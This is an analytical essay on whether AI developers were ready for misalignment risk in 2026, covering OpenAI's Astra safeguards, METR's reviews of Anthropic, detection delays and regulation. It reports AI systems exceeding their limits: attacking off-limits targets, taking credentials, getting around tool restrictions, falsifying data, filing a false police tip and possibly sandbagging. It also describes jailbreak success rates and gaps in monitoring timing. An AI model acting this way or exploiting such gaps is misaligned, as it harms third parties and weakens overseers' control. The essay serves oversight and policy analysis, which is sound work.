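The table compares what OpenAI's 2025 framework specified for the Critical level with what the company devised once it needed the missing parts.

| Question | 2025 framework | What OpenAI devised in 2026 |
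|---|---|---|
| What has to stop? | Further development, until OpenAI specifies standards for the Critical level | A pause in Astra work that lacked the new controls, in some reinforcement learning, and in the largest run |
| Which safeguards against misuse? | Examples for the High level only | Stronger refusal training, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and vetted access to advanced hacking ability |
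| Which safeguards against misalignment? | Examples for the High level only | Alignment tests that can block internal use, a period of restricted internal use, and monitoring of all tool use |
| Which security controls? | A list for the High level only | Stronger isolation of research work and encryption of saved copies of the model |
| How good must they be? | They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same standard, with no published pass mark |

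In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not done so when Astra reached that level, so it had to design the safeguards, test them and decide whether they were good enough while the finished model was still unreleased.

Whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development is debatable. Fortune describes the rule as a commitment to pause once a model reached the threshold, but OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It continued smaller-scale training under the new controls and restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before it confirmed the rating. But the rule did not clearly require a full halt while OpenAI was unsure about the rating, and by the time OpenAI was sure, it considered its safeguards adequate.

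Another developer could exploit this by delaying the rating until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI's framework offers some protection because it also requires extra safeguards when the company forecasts that a model will become Critical. OpenAI started adding these safeguards on 7 August, but the framework does not require a halt at that stage.

### What the misuse results show

The table lists OpenAI's main safeguards for Astra against misuse and misalignment, with the figures it published.

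| Risk | Safeguard | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Training to refuse harmful cyber requests | Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts; Sol refused 59% |
| Misuse | Classifiers and other monitors | Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| Misuse | Vetted access | Astra completed 92% of requests for working demonstrations of an exploit with vetted access, and 2.4% without |
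| Misalignment | Training to respect limits | Astra attacked off-limits targets in none of the tests; Sol did so in 56% |
| Misalignment | Training to respect limits | Astra received 34 higher-severity flags in 54,218 simulated tasks; Sol received 73 |
| Misalignment | Monitoring of reasoning and actions | It costs roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored |

The jailbreak test measures only the model's own refusals, because OpenAI switched off the classifiers that protect the released product. AI attackers wrote the prompts to get past earlier OpenAI models, so Sol's low score partly reflects how OpenAI chose the test. Neither score estimates how often a model refuses in ordinary use. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise familiar attacks.

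About 8.5% of attacks still succeeded against Astra. If each attack had that chance independently, someone who tried 20 would have about an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915²⁰). The safeguards around the model therefore matter a good deal.

The four outside firms found no jailbreak of the outer safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria, which required unlocking forbidden help without badly damaging the model's ability. The firms could see at which stage the system had blocked a request, which is more than an ordinary attacker can see. OpenAI's own automated attackers, which could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI says it has added protections against them. The firms' result is therefore good evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find from outside, but OpenAI thinks that some universal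 jailbreaks probably exist.

Much depends on the vetting, because someone with an ordinary account gets almost no help turning a flaw into a working exploit, while an approved defender usually gets it. The figures for vetted access measure how much OpenAI has unlocked for approved users, not whether it approves the right people. Approved users still face limits. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader set that included work outside the programme's purpose.

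### What the misalignment results show

OpenAI built the test with off-limits targets after the Hugging Face incident. It gave each model some of the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier target, called a honeypot, in the surrounding system. The models had no permission to attack the honeypot. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of cases in the test reported in the system card, and in 59.6% in a slightly updated version that OpenAI ran later in September. Astra never attacked it in either version. It solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of cases and otherwise failed without cheating.

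OpenAI says it did not build training environments to imitate this test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result is therefore some evidence that the effect of this training generalised to a new situation. But the test covered only two kinds of planted target, in unusually difficult hacking tasks, and OpenAI warns that a score of zero does not show that Astra will respect every limit in other settings.

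Tests by UK AISI confirm that warning. The institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out internet access. In a set of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra always considered what it was allowed to do, and often went ahead anyway.

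Astra also frequently considered that UK AISI's exercises might be simulated, sometimes because it had noticed mistakes in the simulation. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation. UK AISI does not yet know whether this is the case, and other companies' models have mistaken real systems for simulations. UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being asked to.

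OpenAI's simulation of ordinary work gives a better idea of how often Astra misbehaves in routine tasks. OpenAI used the replay method it had described in June on 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra and Sol each wrote new endings to these tasks, and an AI monitor graded them. The monitor gives an action a higher-severity flag if a reasonable user would probably not have expected it and would strongly object to it. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages.

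The difference between 34 flags and 73 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Astra's rate was about one in 1,600 tasks, so a million similar tasks would produce roughly 630 flags. No flag for either model reached the highest severity, the level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, which is worth watching because Astra is so good at hacking.

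The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model was asked to pick the real ending from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's new one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but the gap in severe flags was about as large when OpenAI excluded those cases. However, each model produced only one new turn per task, so the simulation provides little evidence about problems that develop over many turns. OpenAI considers the simulation mainly a guide to risk inside the company, since outside customers use the model differently.

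OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. The grader judged misalignment from the reasoning each model wrote, so it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. That is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because Astra also did better in simulated workplaces, where OpenAI counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. The rate of these outcomes fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra without any special instructions about asking for approval.

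Apollo Research, which had advised Google DeepMind on its framework, was more cautious about its own results, concluding that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence in either direction. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days to test, and Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in about half of the samples at its highest reasoning setting.

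The 20% figure measures what OpenAI spends on monitoring, not how much misbehaviour the monitoring catches. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A model could therefore continue for up to an hour, a long time for a capable hacker, without OpenAI missing either target.

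OpenAI extended a similar system to customers when it released Astra. The system works alongside the model and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the system acts. On some programming interfaces, it also cannot connect separate requests into one history or pause the conversation automatically.

Containment may become harder as models improve. OpenAI tested whether Astra could break 22 pieces of software modelled on those in its own internal systems. Astra broke ten of them, compared with one for Sol. These components are only the first layer of security, and OpenAI says its security does not depend on them. Still, the result is a reason to test the other layers again with each new model.

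### From one launch to a general rule

On 28 September, OpenAI published early guidelines proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and how they investigate misalignment incidents. Ideally, the documentation would become a full safety case.

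This trigger would be broader than any in the 2025 framework because it would apply to every frontier run of this kind, whether or not a model had reached a threshold. It would also require the check before a model is ready for release, the stage at which the Hugging Face incident showed that OpenAI was exposed. But OpenAI wrote only that such documentation "should" be required, and it called the guidelines initial and expected them to change.

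OpenAI gave more detail on 18 November, when it described its safeguards from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company trains its models without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. During research, it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to stop.

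An auditor could easily check the 35 seconds by staging an emergency, which makes it one of the most concrete figures any developer has published about misalignment. But the time is counted from the instruction to stop, so it excludes the time needed to notice a problem. The figure also does not cover problems that nobody notices.

OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, more than three months after announcing it. The company said the new version would bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. Until the new version is published, OpenAI's public accounts describe what it did for Astra but do not establish what requirements the next Critical model would have to meet.

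OpenAI therefore still has no published pass mark for misalignment safeguards. It seems to use some internally, because it has alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, and such tests need a definition of failure. OpenAI also says it will not let its ability to monitor models decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that their alignment carries over to new situations. That limit could become a real stopping rule, but OpenAI has not published it, so outsiders would not know if a model had crossed it.

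### Two readings of the episode

On a favourable reading, a threshold for hacking ability produced binding safeguards against misalignment within weeks. OpenAI's rules required it to protect against both malicious users and the model itself, and it delayed parts of Astra's development to do so. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was slowing development as its framework required. OpenAI applied its monitoring to training and evaluations of any model at least as capable as Sol, which was only at the High level, and then extended monitoring to its customers. This reading supports the view that the contrast between misuse and misalignment is exaggerated.

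It also weakens the argument that the science of misalignment is too new for firm rules. Most of what OpenAI added that summer was isolation, monitoring and stricter access, which it could add without knowing how to verify a model's goals. The argument is stronger for the alignment tests, because OpenAI, UK AISI and Apollo all tested the same model and still could not establish how it would behave in situations they had not tried.

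A critic could say that the safeguards came only after an incident and that OpenAI itself judged them sufficient. Fortune reports that OpenAI told reporters the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its own account, OpenAI says it paused training after the incident to strengthen its systems, and some of those pauses began before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical. The possible Critical rating more clearly explains the measures specific to Astra, such as monitoring all of its tool use and pausing work that did not meet the new controls. Because the incident and the possible rating came so close together, nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have done in response to the rating alone.

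The timing also counts against the favourable reading. OpenAI had treated its released models as High in cyber capability since February, and its framework required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment at that level. That requirement had been in force for months but did not prevent the Hugging Face incident, probably because the incident happened during an evaluation, which OpenAI may not have counted as deployment.

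Outside testers contributed evidence about Astra but had no say in its release. OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Critics have also pointed to changes among the staff who assess such risks, but the facts are in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, along with OpenAI's response that the team still exists.

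Some critics think OpenAI drew conclusions that its evidence could not support. The essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* mostly accepts the main claims in OpenAI's safety summary, but argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra deliberately does poor work on safety tasks it dislikes. Williams's job is to detect such behaviour, though his concern does not prove that it occurs.

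The favourable reading is stronger on whether a threshold can make a developer act, because OpenAI's rule led the company to slow down and spend money on a misalignment risk before it was certain the risk was real. But the critical reading is stronger on whether the safeguards were good enough, since the rule gave outsiders no way to judge when OpenAI had done enough to proceed.

The rule also applied partly because Astra was skilled at hacking, which supports Stein-Perlman's complaint in AI Lab Watch about the narrow trigger. Astra's ratings in biology (High) and self-improvement (below High) would not have required misalignment safeguards. A model just as ready to exceed its instructions, but less skilled at hacking, could have gone into large-scale use inside OpenAI without the framework clearly requiring any such safeguards.

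## What the gap implies for readiness

A developer is ready for a dangerous capability if it has a tested safeguard in place when a model gains that capability, or if it stops development until it has one. Outsiders could check this if the developer settles some details in advance. The model should count as having the capability once the developer can no longer rule it out, which is the rule Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4. Someone must have tried hard to defeat the safeguard as it actually runs, and the result must meet a standard the developer wrote down before the test.

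What a developer has to stop depends on the risk. For misuse, holding back the release is mostly enough, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, unless they steal the weights. A misaligned model, however, can do damage before it is released, so a developer that delays the launch but keeps using the model for its own research still faces that risk.

### Applying the definition

| Case | Tested safeguard in place? | What stopped | Ready? |
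|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological weapons, May 2025 | Yes, classifiers that testers had attacked | Nothing had to | Yes, at release |
| OpenAI, High cyber capability, July 2026 | Only in part; it did not monitor the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach | Nothing until after the breach | No |
| OpenAI, possible Critical cyber capability, August 2026 | No, it had not specified any for this level | Some work on Astra and some training | Only in part |
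| Anthropic, automated AI research, November 2026 | Some; the central logs are due in January 2027 | General release of new advanced models | Only in part |

The misuse case is the strongest, but it has a flaw. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the company's 186-page document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. As a result, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". A safeguard can pass its test and then fail in use without anyone noticing, so developers have to keep testing it.

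The other cases involve misalignment, and the rules for it have been in use for less time than the written policies suggest. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly for serious misuse. They produced the pilot as practice for obligations that might apply to later models, and concluded that the risk from misaligned models was very low. About a year later, Anthropic accepted that it had met its threshold for automated research.

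That threshold is an early warning, so meeting it does not mean a catastrophe is close. But the protections are meant to be ready when the warning comes.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic's models

The best outside evidence on misalignment comes from METR, which reviewed the argument about high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions.

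Their best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

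For readiness, the doubts about Anthropic's methods matter more than the agreement about the models of July 2026, because Anthropic would use those methods to notice that a later model was dangerous. If they can't tell a low risk from a higher one, a second "low" rating would provide little reassurance.

METR had raised similar concerns before. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because the model was aware of being evaluated. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so these reviews have some effect on what the company publishes.

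METR now has far more access to Anthropic. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team since 15 October. They have company hardware and workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before this arrangement and did not benefit from it.

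Better access can make a review more informative. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, in the filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic may have crossed the threshold almost four months before saying so.

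Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a fair concern, since publishing research secrets could make the race worse. METR was at least allowed to disclose that the redactions mattered. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question either.

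### Why an inability argument loses strength

A model's limits provide less safety as the model improves. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company's best model could carry out catastrophic sabotage unnoticed, a 5% chance that a model with that skill would try, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.3, or about 1 in 1,300. If the first probability rises as the model improves and the other two stay the same, the overall risk rises in proportion.

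If the next model certainly has the skill and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%, which is twenty times higher. If the new model is also better at getting past monitors, so that the safeguards fail 60% of the time, the risk is 3%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is close in structure to Anthropic's argument. The company can lose its first line of defence, the model's lack of skill, because the next model is better, even if nothing goes wrong in training.

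The argument would then depend on the claims that METR trusts least. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if severe and pervasive misalignment went undetected. The argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that the models have acceptable goals, which is the hardest one to test.

A developer doesn't have to replace the inability argument all at once. It can improve monitoring while its models are still weak, and keep a more capable model away from critical systems until the monitoring is good enough. This would satisfy the definition of readiness, but the developer has to notice when the inability argument no longer holds, and Anthropic's history with the automated-research threshold suggests that noticing can take months.

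### How long it takes to notice

Noticing an incident can also take months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

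Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it had reported over the summer. It informed the agencies and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This step required no progress in alignment research, and Anthropic could have taken it earlier.

Fortune reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

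A more serious incident took longer to find. The fourth break-in that Anthropic described in September had happened in January, during a test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, about seven months later, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company might have taken even longer if an outside reviewer hadn't asked for the records.

Anthropic could answer that its monitoring has since improved. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. It described a new classifier that watches for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a much better design than searching transcripts afterwards, and the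 January and July cases both predate it. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found that models had made use of several misconfigured sandboxes, but this compromised no outside system.

Still, delays like these are long compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September and of Mythos 5.2 in November. A company that takes two months to discover a failure may be finishing its next model by then, and one that takes seven may be several models further on. Minor incidents are probably harder to spot than catastrophic ones, since something like a shortened link is unlikely to draw complaints. But the January break-in was not minor, and a model trying to hide its actions would be harder to catch than one that left everything in its transcript.

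### Stopping at a stated point

One possible inference is that developers should name in advance a point at which they will stop or slow down sharply, and resume only once they can test their safeguards against misalignment. This follows most directly from the definition of readiness. It also fits METR's finding, because a company that relies on its models' limits should know what it will do when those limits disappear.

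Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now accepts part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up. But in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible.

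The best objection to stopping is that the world would be less safe if a single careful company stopped alone. Anthropic argues in its policy that developers with weaker safeguards would then set the pace. Amodei adds that a careful company can influence its competitors while it leads. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become more interested in it. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. Amodei thinks this influence is strongest when the company leads, so a company that stopped alone would lose much of it, along with access to the newest models for its safety research.

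This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but it has less force against a short one. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic has held back the general release of new advanced models, yet neither has stopped competing as a result. The argument also barely applies to pauses that several developers make together, and a company could promise in advance to stop if named rivals did the same.

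The objection is also convenient for the companies that make it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about extinction from AI, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely must do everything they can to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race. He does not claim to know whether building it for that reason is right.

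Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This condition has the same flaw as several clauses in the safety frameworks, because nobody outside the company can tell what evidence would lead it to that conclusion. Slowing down has a related weakness because, without a set standard to meet, researchers can't show whether the extra time was enough.

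### Continuing and testing each generation

The case for continuing begins with an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. They expect that gradual increases in the inputs to AI, such as computing power and research effort, will not produce large, sudden jumps in general capability. If they are right, a developer can test its safety methods on each generation of models, see where they begin to fail and repair them before the next arrives. If a monitor caught 99% of staged attacks by one model, 97% by the next and 93% by the one after, the developer would have a warning that it would not get if the rate fell straight from 99% to 40%.

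OpenAI's experience with Astra is some evidence that this can work. Astra did far better than its predecessor on a honeypot test, which OpenAI could not have designed nearly as well before a model had shown the behavior it tests for. If a company stops building new models, it no longer learns how they fail.

However, the continuity assumption is about inputs and implies little about how fast capabilities advance in calendar time. If AI speeds up its own development, each step might be small but follow the last within weeks. At the doubled rate of progress in Anthropic's threshold, safety teams would have half as long to study each step unless their work sped up equally. The assumption may also be false. Anthropic's August report lists as one limitation of its argument that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

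Some hope that AI will speed up alignment research too. It already speeds up some safety work, such as Anthropic's search for jailbreaks, but that task had a clear score. AI systems make the fastest progress where a program can check the result, which is true of much capability research and of attacks on classifiers, but less true of finding out whether a model has the right goals. AI may therefore widen the gap between misuse safeguards and misalignment mitigations before it narrows it.

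Using AI for this work also raises the question of whether to trust it, since diffuse sandbagging is hard to detect. Defenders can answer that each model only has to be trustworthy enough to help oversee the next, and that people can check many results more easily than they can produce them. That may well be right for experiments with clear outcomes, but it is a weaker defence for judgments about which experiments to run or when the evidence is good enough.

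Continuing is most defensible when the developer learns faster than its models change. The detection delays of 2026 suggest that this was not reliably the case. Real-time monitoring could shorten these delays. A developer that wants to rely on continuity should publish how long it takes to discover a failure.

### Will and money

Others attribute the shortfall less to science than to what companies choose to fund. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Benton, who was about to join METR when he wrote this, thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

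The incidents give this view considerable support. They involved a configuration error at Anthropic and an unmonitored evaluation at OpenAI, and both companies tightened their controls within weeks, mostly with methods they already had.

The companies can point to large sacrifices in reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin's complaints included deals for $500 billion in computing, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and the removal of Anthropic's promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. Amodei answered that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy changes were necessary for flexibility. He also listed actions that he said had been costly, including very strong biological safeguards, the delay of the Mythos model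 and support for California's AI law.

Amodei's examples show that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but his clearest technical example is a defence against misuse. This is consistent with Benton's complaint, but the same pattern would appear if misuse were the area where spending produced results.

The best objection to this view is that a larger budget can't buy methods that don't exist yet. It would pay for complete logs, better sandboxes and more people to read alerts, but it would not produce a reliable test of a model's goals next year. METR's main doubt was whether Anthropic's methods could detect a higher risk. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction. He thinks Anthropic could achieve safety if that mainly requires operational excellence and people who care, but that the outlook is grim for every developer if the problems go well beyond that.

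The failures that outsiders know about so far have mostly been operational. This is a reason to fix operations first, since companies can make those repairs now. It is only weak evidence that nothing deeper is wrong, because companies would have the most trouble finding subtler failures.

### What outside rules require

A company under competitive pressure might keep a promise more reliably if the law required both it and its rivals to do so. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, and the European Union's code of practice both address loss of control. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is less developed.

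| Rule | Status | Main requirements that bear on loss of control | Who sets the acceptable level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law for large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal use; report critical incidents | The developer |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Assess loss of control; proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
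| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors; standards for internal controls to follow | Not yet settled |

SB 53 counts a model evading its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must explain how they manage such risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. Several of the companies' own rules are less strict about internal use.

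The law does not specify how good the protections have to be. A developer writes its own framework, must comply with it, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. That makes promises more binding but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing this by adding a weaker compliance framework, with no binding provisions on internal deployment, alongside its main policy. Amodei defends this, too, as flexibility.

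SB 53 would also do little about slow detection. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company that overlooks a break-in for seven months therefore misses no deadline in that time. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow, and a false police tip that injured nobody would probably not meet it.

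The EU code comes closer to a stopping rule. Every signatory must assess loss of control as one of four risks, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories define measurable levels of risk, allow a safety margin, and may develop, release or use a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must normally bring in independent evaluators. If a model copies its own weights out of the company, they must report it within five days of finding out.

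On paper, this is the second half of the definition of readiness, that development goes no further without an acceptable case. But the signatory decides what is acceptable and chooses the measurements. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, does not tie particular safeguards to its levels for loss of control. The AI Office can question such choices, and a firm regulator could make the code stricter. The code itself does not set a catch rate for monitors, a limit on covert capability or a maximum time for noticing an incident.

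American federal policy is harder to assess because part of it is secret. Tech Policy Press published five questions about a separate, unpublished government framework for reviewing frontier models. The article argues that a developer can't meaningfully challenge a decision it doesn't understand, and that it should get written reasons and a right of appeal. It also cites reports that the administration told the federal centre that tests AI models to stop publishing its assessments. If the government has a pass mark, outsiders can't see it, including companies that want to prepare for it.

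The Accord may produce a public pass mark for containment, which no current framework has. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could already measure the share of staged sabotage attempts that a company's monitors catch, and how long the company takes to find the ones they miss. If the standards include required figures for these measures, they would set a pass mark. If they only require each company to have a process, auditors will check each company against its own rules.
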